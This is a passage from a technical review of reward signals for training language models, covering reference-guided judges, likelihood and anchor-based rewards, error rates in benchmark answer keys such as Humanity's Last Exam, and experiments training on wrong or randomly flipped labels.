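| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.6% | 85.9% |
| Average of all 11 | 73.7% | 79.1% |

Weak judges gained most, probably because the reference supplied facts they lacked. The judge also needed instructions for using the reference. An older prompt that included the GPT-4o reference but little guidance reached only 74.0%. The better prompt included instructions to check facts against the reference and assess how closely each answer matched it.

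The researchers also tried references from much weaker models. Without a reference, Llama-3.1-70B agreed with the human verdicts 83.2% of the time on four of the datasets. Agreement rose to 85.6% with a reference from GPT-4o and to 85.0% with one from Mistral-Nemo, which has 12 billion parameters, but only to 83.4% with one from Tulu-2-7B. (Another appendix of the paper gives 80.3% as the figure without a reference, which matches this judge's score on one of the datasets.) The Tulu reference still raised the smaller Qwen-2.5-7B's agreement from 71.0% to 73.1%, so how useful a reference is depends on how much the judge already knows.

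Editing references by hand improved the judges further. A researcher rewrote the references for 23 pairs that GPT-4o had misjudged using its own references, and GPT-4o's agreement with humans rose from 86.8% to 88.4% on a dataset of 319 deliberately misleading pairs. The test favored this result because GPT-4o had been wrong on all 23 pairs, so its score on them couldn't fall.

### Training on the judge's labels

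Shi and colleagues then used such judges to label pairs for DPO. Each model first went through supervised fine-tuning on DeepSeek-V3's answers, then judged its own new answers using DeepSeek-V3's as references. For comparison, they trained the same fine-tuned models on pairs labeled in other ways.

Two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, measured the results by having a language model compare each reply with one from GPT-4. AlpacaEval has more open-ended requests, while Arena-Hard has more coding and mathematics.

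| Source of the DPO labels | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Judge without a reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Judge with a reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Trained reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

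Giving the judge a reference added between 2.3 and 5.6 points, and the result roughly equaled training on labels from the reward model ArmoRM. ArmoRM needs a large set of preference labels, whereas the 60,000 DeepSeek-V3 reference answers cost about $40. But most of the improvement from DPO came without the reference. On AlpacaEval, Llama gained 13.6 points when the judge had no reference and another 5.6 when it had one.

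The comparison method mattered more than access to the reference. ROUGE and BERTScore used the same DeepSeek-V3 answers as the reference-based judge, yet scored lower in every column than a judge that did not use them. Shared wording is a poor substitute for a judge's verdict when the model has already learned to imitate the reference's style.

Chang and colleagues got better results from word overlap than Shi and colleagues did. With BLEU as the GRPO reward, their models were competitive with ones trained on a reward model across four instruction-following benchmarks. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they used different overlap scores, training algorithms and reward models. A likely reason for the difference is that Shi and colleagues' policies had already trained on the same texts that ROUGE compared their outputs with, so they had less to learn from matching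 those texts more closely.

### Replacing strong references with weak ones

Shi and colleagues also repeated the Llama experiment with references from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model than DeepSeek-V3. The final AlpacaEval score fell from 73.1 to 44.4, but the full results don't support the conclusion that weak references ruin the judge's labels.

| Stage | AlpacaEval, strong references | AlpacaEval, weak references | Arena-Hard, strong references | Arena-Hard, weak references |
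|---|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 53.9 | 28.7 | 42.2 | 40.7 |
| DPO, judge without a reference | 67.5 | 42.6 | 53.8 | 41.7 |
| DPO, judge with a reference | 73.1 | 44.4 | 58.7 | 58.3 |
| Gain from showing the reference | +5.6 | +1.8 | +4.9 | +16.6 |

The same references served as targets for supervised fine-tuning, so the weak-reference run began DPO with a worse model. It finished 28.7 points below the strong-reference run on AlpacaEval, and 25.2 points of that gap existed before DPO began. DPO with the reference-guided judge added 15.7 points in the weak-reference run and 19.2 in the strong-reference run. Most of the gap therefore came from training the model to imitate weak answers, and much less came from using those answers to judge new ones.

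On Arena-Hard, training with weak references led to almost the same final score as training with strong ones. Surprisingly, showing the weak references to the judge raised the score by 16.6 points, over three times the gain from strong references. The gain was so large because the run without a reference improved by only 1.0 point over its starting model, whereas the same procedure gained 11.6 points in the strong-reference experiment. Perhaps a judge that had learned from GPT-4o-mini was too weak to label coding and mathematics answers unaided, so even a mediocre reference helped a great deal. References also helped substantially on coding and mathematics questions in the strong-reference experiment. But with only one reported run per condition, a single poor run could also explain the result.

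The fine-tuned model is both the starting policy and the judge, so changing the references changed the policy, the judge and the text the judge consulted. To isolate the effect of that text, researchers would have to keep one fine-tuned model and swap only the references in its judging prompt.

### Likelihood rewards on short and long answers

Likelihood rewards use the reference without a judge. Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared several versions on two 3-billion-parameter models, Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5. Of their four datasets, two have short mathematical answers, one has long proofs, and one, Alpaca, has long replies to general instructions.

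The table gives the results for Llama on MATH. The first column uses the answer the model writes when it always picks the most probable next token, and the second uses an answer written by picking each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Perplexity measures how improbable the reference is under the model, and a value of 1 means the model gives every token in the reference a probability of 1.

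| Reward | Correct, most probable | Correct, sampled | Perplexity of the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.1% | 10.8% | 67.3 |
| 1 for a match, 0 otherwise | 42.7% | 41.4% | 13.9 |
| Probability of the reference | 44.2% | 41.4% | 7.1 |
| Average probability per token | 44.0% | 38.4% | 3.0 |
| Log-probability of the reference | 43.3% | 34.7% | 2.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, no reasoning | 14.4% | 10.0% | 2.6 |

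All the reinforcement-learning rewards did about equally well when the model gave its most probable answer. The paper concludes that likelihood rewards beat simple matching here, but the differences are small, and in one of the four model-dataset combinations the log-probability reward scored slightly lower (37.9% against 38.3%).

The log-probability reward did worse on sampled answers. A model that lowers the reference's probability from 1% to 0.01% loses 4.6 points under the log-probability reward but only 0.0099 under the plain probability reward. Log-probability therefore trains the model to keep some probability on every plausible answer. This lowers perplexity but makes the model sample less likely answers more often.

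This sensitivity could also matter when a reference is wrong. If the policy gives the reference a probability near zero, a plain probability reward is almost the same for every rollout, while a log-probability reward still differs clearly between rollouts that make the reference slightly more or less likely. Kwiatkowski and colleagues subtract the group's mean reward but don't divide by the standard deviation, so this difference in scale carries over to the update. Their experiments don't include deliberately wrong references.

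Plain probability failed as a reward on long answers, as expected given how tiny its values are there. Qwen's perplexity on the reference proofs stayed at 3.27 with this reward but fell to 2.77 with log-probability. Supervised fine-tuning without any reasoning also reached 2.77, and the log-probability run had turned into supervised fine-tuning. The model's reasoning shrank from 226 tokens to 5, which is just the formatting around an empty thought.

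The reasoning shrank partly because the starting models gave the reference a higher probability after shorter reasoning. Reinforcement learning picked up that correlation early. In mathematics with short answers, the reasoning later grew longer again, but with long answers it never did. A penalty for short reasoning or a stronger KL penalty kept the reasoning from shrinking but made the results worse. Tang and colleagues had trained about ten times longer, using the version that averages over several lines of reasoning, and eventually did better than supervised fine-tuning on long answers. Reasoning may therefore help if training is long enough.

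The results reported for the long answers are again likelihoods of the reference, so they show how well each model predicts that text, not how good its own proofs are.

The likelihood baseline in Cai and colleagues' RARO experiments looks much weaker than these results, possibly because of how they scaled it. They multiplied the log-probability by 0.1 and didn't let the reward fall below −1. A policy that gives each word of a poem a probability of 0.7 reaches −1 after about 28 words, so for longer poems every rollout would get the same reward. They also tried a version based on the average per token and reported the better of the two. The poor score on poems is therefore weak evidence against log-probability rewards in general.

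### Counting wins over several anchors

Wang and colleagues' method, RRC, rewards a rollout for the number of comparisons it wins. The more common approach uses the probability that a judge model prefers the rollout to one other reply. Wang and colleagues tested both on Llama-3.1-8B, with a judge of the same size that they trained on 40,500 human preferences.

| Reward | AlpacaEval2 | ArenaHardV2 | WildBench |
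|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 |
| Score from a conventional reward model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 |
| Judge's probability, one comparison | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 |
| Wins against the other rollouts | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 |
| Wins against eight anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 |
| Wins against eight anchors, eight votes each | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 |

All three benchmarks test models on open-ended requests, and higher scores are better. The AlpacaEval2 scores aren't comparable with Shi and colleagues' AlpacaEval scores, because GPT-5 made the final comparisons here.

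Most of the improvement on AlpacaEval2 and WildBench came from counting wins in comparisons among the rollouts, which use no stored answer. Anchors added 0.7 points on AlpacaEval2, 1.5 on WildBench and 2.0 on ArenaHardV2. But in one set of runs on Qwen2.5-7B, where the policy answered without reasoning first and the judge was smaller, comparisons among rollouts scored higher than anchors on AlpacaEval2 (34.8 versus 32.8). Anchors are a reasonable choice, but these results don't show that they are clearly better than comparing rollouts with each other.

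The baseline compared each rollout with a single reply from the current policy, while the anchor runs used eight replies from a frozen model. The improvement from 35.8 to 39.4 therefore combines the effects of counting, using more comparison texts and keeping those texts fixed.

Performance rose with the number of anchors, but most of the gain came from the first 8 or 16. At 256 anchors, performance leveled off or fell slightly. Wang and colleagues suspect that so many replies from one model become repetitive.

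Each reported model is the one that performed best on a validation set among checkpoints saved every 100 steps. This is a sensible way to produce a good model, but it hides any decline late in training, when saturated anchors would do the most harm.

### When rubric scores stop separating answers

Work on rubrics provides evidence on saturation over time. A rubric is a list of criteria for one question, usually with weights, and a judge scores each reply by how well it meets them. As with an anchor, the judge applies the same standard to every rollout for a question. But a reply can't lose to a rubric, and a rubric can include qualities that no stored reply has.

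Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, trained Qwen3-8B both to answer questions and to write the rubrics. Training switched between the two tasks on a fixed schedule. Every 200 steps, the researchers used the same 100 prompts to count how often all the rollouts for a prompt received the same score, in which case GRPO gets no learning signal from that prompt.

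| Training step | Prompts with identical scores | Rubrics in valid format | Rubrics with redundant criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 32% | 70% | 28% |
| 400 | 27% | 87% | 16% |
| 600 | 27% | 99% | 23% |
| 800 | 29% | 95% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 44% | 82% | 23% |

More than a quarter of the prompts were useless at every checkpoint, and the share jumped near the end. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the average score on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 to 61.0. The experiment shows that updating rubrics on a schedule doesn't guarantee that they keep distinguishing between the policy's answers. Because the rubrics changed during training, it doesn't measure how fixed rubrics become less effective over time.

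Bad formatting can't fully explain the identical scores, because 27% of the prompts still produced them at step 600, when almost all the rubrics were valid. But the jump at step 1,000 coincided with a drop in valid rubrics, so it may partly reflect a rubric writer that had become worse. The 44% also has a standard error of about 5 points, since there were only 100 prompts.

When replies get identical scores, the rubric may be failing to distinguish replies that really differ, or the policy may have started writing nearly the same reply every time. Chen and colleagues' method, RACE, checks for this by measuring how much the replies vary in wording and meaning. If the replies are alike, RACE leaves the group out of training. If they vary, it saves the highest- and lowest-scoring replies and later trains the rubric writer to separate them more clearly. Training switches to the rubric writer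 when too many groups have high and nearly equal scores, instead of after a fixed number of steps. The researchers report better results than the strongest fixed-schedule method on all eight tasks they tested.

The same check would be useful with anchors. A high share of wins often means the anchor has become too easy, but if the replies are nearly identical, a stronger anchor may only turn a group of wins into a group of losses.

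Training rubrics this way can reinforce the old rubric's mistakes. The saved pair keeps the order that the old rubric gave it, and the rubric writer gets more reward for widening the gap in the same direction. If the old rubric put the worse reply first by a small margin, the writer learns to produce a rubric that puts it first by a larger margin.

### How far a policy can get past its reference

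RARO's incentives are closer to those of a matching reward, although it looks like a comparison reward. The critic is rewarded for recognizing the expert's answer, whether or not that answer is better. If the policy learned to avoid the clumsy lines that experts sometimes leave in their poems, the critic could earn 1 by picking the clumsier poem as the expert's, and the policy would get 0 for its improvement. The method's derivation implies the same thing, since it starts from the goal of maximizing the probability of the expert answers. In practice, the policy never came close to the experts' level. GPT-5 preferred the expert's poem in most comparisons, so the experiment can't show what happens once the policy is better.

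Shi and colleagues' models also scored below DeepSeek-V3, which wrote their references. Llama reached 73.1 on AlpacaEval and 58.7 on Arena-Hard, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 84.8 and 94.9. The judge is told to discourage material beyond the reference, which might hold a policy back, but this would only show with a policy at least as good as the reference.

RRC gives the clearest sign that a policy can surpass the answers it trains against. Training raised the policy's AlpacaEval2 score from 27.4 to 41.3. The anchors came from a frozen model, and if that model was the starting policy, as is usual, their quality would also be at the 27.4 level. This agrees with the prediction that a comparison reward keeps working after the policy becomes somewhat better than the anchor, but it doesn't show where progress would have stopped.

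To find that point, researchers could train copies of one policy with the same judge, giving each copy references of a different quality. They would keep training well after the copies had begun to win most comparisons, record how many groups had identical rewards, and have people compare the resulting replies. Human readers would matter because GPT models judged the open-ended results for RARO, RRC and Shi and colleagues' runs, and a policy that has learned to score well with one language model may also score well with another.

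## Audits of answer keys: how often references are wrong or incomplete

Ordinary datasets have less carefully prepared references than most of the experiments above. Auditors find wrong reference answers, references that leave out a valid answer, questions too vague to have a single answer, and matchers that reject correct answers.

Audits also report two easily confused rates, the share of all questions that have a fault and the share of rejected answers that deserved a reward.

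### Mathematics training data

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, audited Big-Math-RL-Verified, a training set of over 250,000 mathematics problems. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote four answers to each problem, and a common matcher, Prime Verifier, rejected 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two language models then compared each rejected answer with the key, and both accepted 87,000 (38.5%). The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and disagreed with one.

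The 38% is a share of the rejected answers, not of all the model's answers, as the paper's abstract says. The model gave four answers to each of 250,000 problems, or a million in total, so the matcher wrongly rejected at most about 9% of them.

The most common cause of mistaken rejections was ordinary language in the key or the answer. Formatting came next, followed by differences in notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other. In the CN_K12 part of the dataset, more than half of the rejections were mistakes.

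This method finds matcher failures, but it can't measure how many keys are wrong, because both language models used the key as their standard. They did flag three questions whose keys were wrong.

Xu and colleagues also checked the matcher during training on 5,000 hard problems from the set. It wrongly rejected about 20% of the rollouts. Early in training, it marked no rollout correct for 50% of the questions, compared with 35% for the language models. The choice of problems probably raised these figures, because the researchers picked problems on which the matcher had accepted exactly one of the four earlier answers, which favors problems it handles badly.

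Minor settings cause many of these failures. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, two configurations of the same matching library disagreed on 49.9% of the equivalent rewrites. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of one configuration's failures on answers it was supposed to handle. The audit also found a matcher that wrongly accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

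### Code and scientific computing

Gupta and Joshi also collect error rates for the references. About 11% of the reference solutions are wrong in HumanEval, a set of Python problems, and about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a collection of human judgments of individual steps in mathematical reasoning. Zhu and Kang found faulty labels in their own checks of mathematics and database-query data.

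Programming datasets usually store tests instead of a single answer, and stricter tests aren't always better. When researchers inspected programs that passed the original tests of the MBPP dataset but failed an extended set, only about half were wrong.

*SciCode-Verified* (2026) reports an expert review of all 65 test problems in SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark. The reviewers found 263 defects, about four per problem. Some stored numerical values were wrong, some tolerances were badly set, and some prompts left out a constraint that the solution needed. Most of the defects were scientific rather than clerical, so finding them required specialists. The total doesn't show how many problems had a wrong key, because it combines several kinds of defect and one problem can have many.

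### When the model is right and the key is wrong

Specialists also make mistakes in their own answer keys. For *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), physicists contributed 50 unpublished research calculations with solutions. The organizers first marked OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra wrong on several of them, then consulted the contributors and found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the contributors corrected these errors, the model's answer was right in every such case. Its final score, with web search, was 49 out of 50.

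Two other questions didn't fully specify their conventions, so more than one answer was valid. Chandra and colleagues widened the key to accept the conventions the models had used, but a model that used another reasonable convention could still lose credit.

Such cases make up a growing share of apparent failures as models improve. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and 30 of its keys (3%) are wrong. Assume the model is equally accurate on all the questions and never gives the same wrong answer as a key, and the matcher compares answers with keys without error. If the model is 70% accurate, it makes 300 real errors. It also correctly answers 21 of the 30 questions with wrong keys, and the matcher marks those answers wrong.

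| True accuracy | Real errors | Right answers marked wrong | Share of failures where the model is right | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 300 | 21 | 7% | 67.9% |
| 97% | 30 | 29 | 49% | 94.1% |
| 99% | 10 | 30 | 75% | 96.0% |

In general, if a fraction $e$ of the keys is wrong and the model's accuracy is $a$, the share of apparent failures in which the model is right is

$$\frac{ea}{1 - a(1-e)}.$$

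The number of wrong answer keys stays the same from the first row to the last, while the model's real errors become rare.

Matcher errors add to the effect. If the matcher also rejects 10% of the correct answers on questions with sound keys, a model that is 70% accurate is right in 23% of its apparent failures, and a model that is 97% accurate is right in 80% of them. Xu and colleagues' figure of 38.5% therefore depends on the model that wrote the answers as well as on the matcher. A stronger model would probably have produced a higher figure on the same data.

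### Humanity's Last Exam

The same arithmetic applies when developers build a dataset from questions that models fail. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) sent a question to expert reviewers only if the leading models of the time got it wrong. A question with a wrong key easily passes such a filter, because a model that answers it correctly appears to fail. If 3% of the submitted keys were wrong and the screening models could solve 90% of the other questions, wrong keys would make up 24% of the questions that pass the filter.

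Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy in full, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

FutureHouse, an organization that builds AI research agents, used a literature-search agent and outside experts to audit the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. Ríos attributes the high error rate to how the exam's questions were selected.

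Phan and colleagues, who made the exam, responded with their own check. In a revised version of their paper, they put the rate at 18% for a health-focused subset, or 25% under a count closer to FutureHouse's. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how to count, but even the lower figure is far above 3%.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba later reviewed all 2,500 questions, using outside experts, eight attempts by each of several models, and a final decision by their own experts. They approved 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the explanation stored with the answer, so the 1,143 isn't a count of wrong keys. Among the 1,832 questions that weren't approved at first, about half of the stored answers were valid. The rest, over a third of the whole exam, were wrong or couldn't be confirmed.

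One of the wrong keys was for a question about speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The question was how often the target accepts a proposal if both are the same model. In theory it always does, but the key's answer was less than always, with tiny numerical differences between computer chips' routines given as the reason.

The tested models' accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on questions whose text or answer Zhai and colleagues corrected. GPT-5.2 went from 14% to 52%. This suggests that the models had often been right when the original key marked them wrong, although the corrections also made some vague questions answerable. The gain may be somewhat inflated because the experts consulted model answers when deciding what to correct.

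### Sorting the faults in physics benchmarks

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) separates errors in the answer key from errors in matching answers to it, which audits that only compare scores before and after corrections can't do. The researchers ran GPT-5.6-Sol, another OpenAI model, on 502 questions from four benchmarks and asked physics PhD students to review all 250 rejected answers. In the table, "grader" means whatever program or judge compared the answer with the key.

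| Benchmark | Questions | Rejected | Faulty question or key | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 100 | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 502 | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

The model was at fault in 5% of the rejections. On HLE-Physics and PHYBench it had up to five attempts, and reviewers saw a question only if all five failed. This excluded many of the model's occasional mistakes, so the 5% understates how often it makes them.

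One HLE-Physics key gave −√2 for a ratio of two quantities that can't be negative; the correct answer is 2 − √2. A PRISM-Physics question about an electron's time of flight gave no distance or speed. On PHYBench, the grader gave no credit for a rope tension of $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the key had the same value written as $\sqrt{6}P/18$. Only the HLE-Physics example is a wrong key, but the audit counts wrong keys together with vague questions like the PRISM-Physics one, so its total of 143 faults is an upper limit on the number of wrong keys among the rejected questions.

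At least 143 of the 502 questions from the four benchmarks, or 28%, are faulty. The share could be higher because the students didn't review the 252 questions that the model had apparently answered correctly, and some of those may be vague or have wrong keys that the model matched.

Ansari and colleagues avoided this problem on two other benchmarks, where specialists reviewed questions whether or not the model had failed them. In CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter physics, they found faults in 30 of the 50 questions. One question asked for all the true statements in a list, and the key left one out. In CritPt, a set of research-level problems, they found faults in 21 of the 56 questions they reviewed. They didn't have CritPt's official keys, so these faults were all in the questions. One question asked for an energy without fixing a convention that changes the answer by a factor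 of four.

Expert labels are uncertain as well. Two students reviewed 196 of the rejected answers and disagreed on 56. In 34 of those disputes, one blamed the question or key and the other blamed the grader, so neither thought the model was wrong. But the students saw a preliminary review written by an AI, which may have pushed them toward the same conclusion. They also had to choose one of three categories, while Zhai and colleagues could call an item uncertain and did so for about two thirds of the physics questions they hadn't approved.

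### From error rates to training

An error rate doesn't say how much training suffers. That depends on how often rollouts match the wrong keys, which most audits don't record.

The spread of errors across questions also matters. If a matcher rejects 10% of correct answers at random, a group of eight correct rollouts usually keeps most of its rewards. If it instead rejects every correct answer to one question in ten, correct rollouts on those questions never earn a reward. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between matcher failures on the eight rollouts for a question, so real matchers seem to fall between these cases. Part of that correlation may come from some questions being harder.

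*From Accuracy to Robustness* finds that rule-based matchers reject more correct answers as the policy gets stronger, so an audit of answers from early in training can overstate the matcher's reliability.

Most expert audits cover test sets, and error rates in training sets may be higher or lower. Test sets are small enough for specialists to read, and outsiders have a reason to look for mistakes in them. But tests such as Humanity's Last Exam contain unusually hard questions, selected with a filter that tends to keep questions with wrong keys. A training set of 250,000 school exercises may have a lower error rate, but it is probably too large for anyone to check in full.

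Developers can bring the same filter into training when they select hard questions. If they keep questions that the policy rarely gets right, they will also keep questions with wrong keys. Dropping questions on which every rollout fails removes many of these, but it keeps the harmful ones, where some rollouts match the wrong key.

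## Training experiments with wrong reference answers

Researchers disagree about how much wrong reference answers harm training. In 2025, two groups reported that models learned almost as well from wrong reference answers, or from rewards with many random errors, as from correct ones. In 2026, Zhu and Kang replied that many of the supposedly wrong reference answers were correct, and that wrong ones do considerable damage.

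### Gains from incorrect labels

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized for mathematics, on problems from the DeepScaleR collection. To get incorrect labels, they took the model's most common answer to each problem and kept only the problems where a checker found that this answer didn't match the answer key. They then used GRPO to reward rollouts that gave the incorrect answer. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training, and the table shows the gains in percentage points.

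| What earned a reward of 1 | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | +29.1 | +15.3 |
| Matching an incorrect label | +24.1 | +10.2 |
| A coin flip | +21.4 | +10.2 |
| Putting any answer in a box | +13.8 | +10.3 |

On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model, correct labels had a clear advantage. The other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

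Incorrect labels also helped the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models. OLMo2 models, however, improved substantially only with correct labels, and Llama models gained little or got worse with incorrect ones.

Shao and colleagues attribute much of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency, before this training, to write Python code in its answers. It did so in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it had no way to run the code. Of these answers, 61% were correct, compared with 28% of the rest. Training with incorrect labels raised the share of answers with code to about 90%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%.

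Code can't be the whole explanation, because incorrect labels helped just as much on MATH-500 when answers with code got no reward, though the gains shrank on harder tests. The researchers suggest that many incorrect labels are close to the truth, so the reasoning that leads to them is mostly sound. Incorrect labels may also work partly as a format reward, since a rollout has to present a readable final answer to match any label.

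Coin-flip rewards need another explanation, because they are unrelated to the answer and their advantages average out to zero. Shao and colleagues point to GRPO's clipping, which limits how far one step can change a probability. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A word with a probability of 0.9 can rise by at most 11%, to 1, so clipping never limits its increases but does stop its decreases at 20%. Words the model already favors therefore become more likely. Without clipping, coin-flip rewards gave no reliable improvement. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also studies clipped training on random rewards and concludes that it mainly changes how varied the policy's output is.

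The benchmark may also have inflated the gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) retested such rewards because Qwen might already have seen the test problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark that the model couldn't have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

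### Randomly flipped rewards

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, kept the reference answers correct but corrupted the rewards. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems with PPO, an older algorithm that uses a second network to estimate the expected reward. For a random share of questions, they reversed the reward of every rollout, so that wrong answers received 1 and right answers 0.

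Accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 75.85% without flips and at 72.02% with 40% of the questions flipped. At 50%, training failed. Rad and colleagues' formula gives the same threshold, since $J$ is zero at 50% flips. At 40%, a correct answer earns the reward 60% of the time and an incorrect one 40%, so $J$ is 0.2 and learning should be slow but in the right direction.

Llama-3.1-8B fell to 0% on MATH-500 with 30% flips, which the formula doesn't explain. $J$ is 0.4 at that flip rate, so the model should only have learned more slowly. Lv and colleagues conclude that only models with strong reasoning ability tolerate this much noise.

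The researchers believe that wrong answers often contain useful reasoning, which makes them worth rewarding. To test this, they ignored the final answer and rewarded 40 phrases such as "we know that" and "first, I need to". Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then fell as Qwen's reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space before answering. This suggests that Qwen needs very little information from the answer key to reach about 70%.

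Much of the rise from about 5% to 72% in Lv and colleagues' experiment may come from the model learning to answer in the expected form, because Shao and colleagues measured the same model at 41.6% on the same benchmark before any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar criticism of several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. They argue that if training improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model with a better prompt, which requires no training.

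Flipped rewards are also a milder test than wrong keys, because a flip rewards every wrong answer equally, while a wrong key rewards one particular wrong answer. A wrong key also rewards the same mistake every time the question comes up, but in this experiment few questions, if any, were likely to repeat. The reported curves cover 150 steps with batches of 128, so training used at most 19,200 of the 57,000 problems, probably no more than once each.

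Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for whole questions because they thought flipping individual rollouts would have little effect. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence against this. In one set of programming experiments, flipping the rewards of 10% of individual rollouts lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping up to 15% of whole groups left the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run. GRPO's normalization may explain the difference. If all 16 rollouts in a group are correct, flipping every reward leaves the rewards equal and has no effect, but flipping a single reward gives that correct rollout an advantage of −3.9.

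### Checking the incorrect labels

Zhu and Kang took Shao and colleagues' incorrect labels and read 20 of them. Eight were correct. They then checked the whole set in four stages:

1. GPT-5 Pro listed all the valid answers to each problem, given the problem and its original key.
2. A matcher compared the supposedly incorrect label with every answer on the list.
3. GPT-5 judged the labels that the matcher hadn't recognized as correct.
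4. The researchers inspected 100 of the judgments by hand, added the errors they found to the judge's instructions, and repeated the process with a new sample.

The last sample of 100 contained no errors, which puts the judge's error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. Mistakes by GPT-5 Pro matter less. If it lists a false answer and a label matches that answer, the researchers lose a usable wrong label, but no correct label gets into the set.

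The check removed 16.4% of the labels and left 12,769 problems. In 9.0% of the original set, a model's valid answer had been collected as an incorrect label because the key omitted it. The other removed labels were valid answers in a form that the original checker hadn't recognized.

The first sample of 20 fits poorly with the final figure. If only 16.4% of the labels were correct, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct labels only about 1% of the time. The sample may have been unrepresentative by chance, or the check may have missed some correct labels. Zhu and Kang describe 16% as a minimum.

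### What truly wrong labels cost

Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the remaining labels, all of which should have been wrong. Accuracy was lower than with correct labels by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, another high-school competition. Training on the wrong labels also did no better than rewarding any answer in a box.

Scores fell steadily as the share of wrong labels grew. The average drop across the benchmarks was 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels and 9.8 points with 100%. Answers also became shorter, averaging 1,343 tokens on AIME after training on correct labels and 932 after training on wrong ones.

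The wrong labels also reduced pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 30% of the time. Its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@8 is 94%. If training raises the first problem to 80% and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 40%, but pass@8 falls to 50%.

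Similarly, in Zhu and Kang's experiment, the model trained on wrong labels beat the untrained model only at $k = 1$, and was up to 6.1 points worse with more attempts. The model trained on correct labels had the highest pass@k in the comparison. This fits the theory, since the wrong labels came from the model's own most common mistakes.

### How far the two studies disagree

Shao and colleagues also found that incorrect labels gave worse results than correct ones, but their gap on MATH-500 was 5.0 points, compared with Zhu and Kang's 9.0. The correct labels mixed into the original set can explain part of the difference. Zhu and Kang's models lost another 8.3 points when the share of wrong labels rose from 10% to 100%. If the loss grows evenly with that share, replacing 16.4% of the wrong labels with correct ones would recover about 1.5 points.

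Longer training may explain some of the remaining difference. Zhu and Kang trained for about 600 steps, and their model with wrong labels peaked at around step 200 and then got worse. Shao and colleagues reported results after 300 steps. Isolating the effect of the correct labels hidden among the wrong ones would require training on the set before and after the check with the same settings. Zhu and Kang compared the checked wrong labels with correct labels, random labels and format rewards, but not with the unchecked set.

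The studies disagree much more about improvement over the untrained model. Shao and colleagues report that training on incorrect labels raised the MATH-500 score by 24.1 points, while Zhu and Kang's model trained on incorrect labels scored about the same as the untrained one. Correct labels beat incorrect ones by 9 points in Zhu and Kang's study, so they can have gained only about 9 points over the untrained model, compared with 29.1 in *Spurious Rewards*. The untrained model must have scored much higher in Zhu and Kang's evaluation. This supports the criticism that a poor starting score makes almost any training look effective, so the large gains from incorrect labels are weak evidence about whether correct labels matter.

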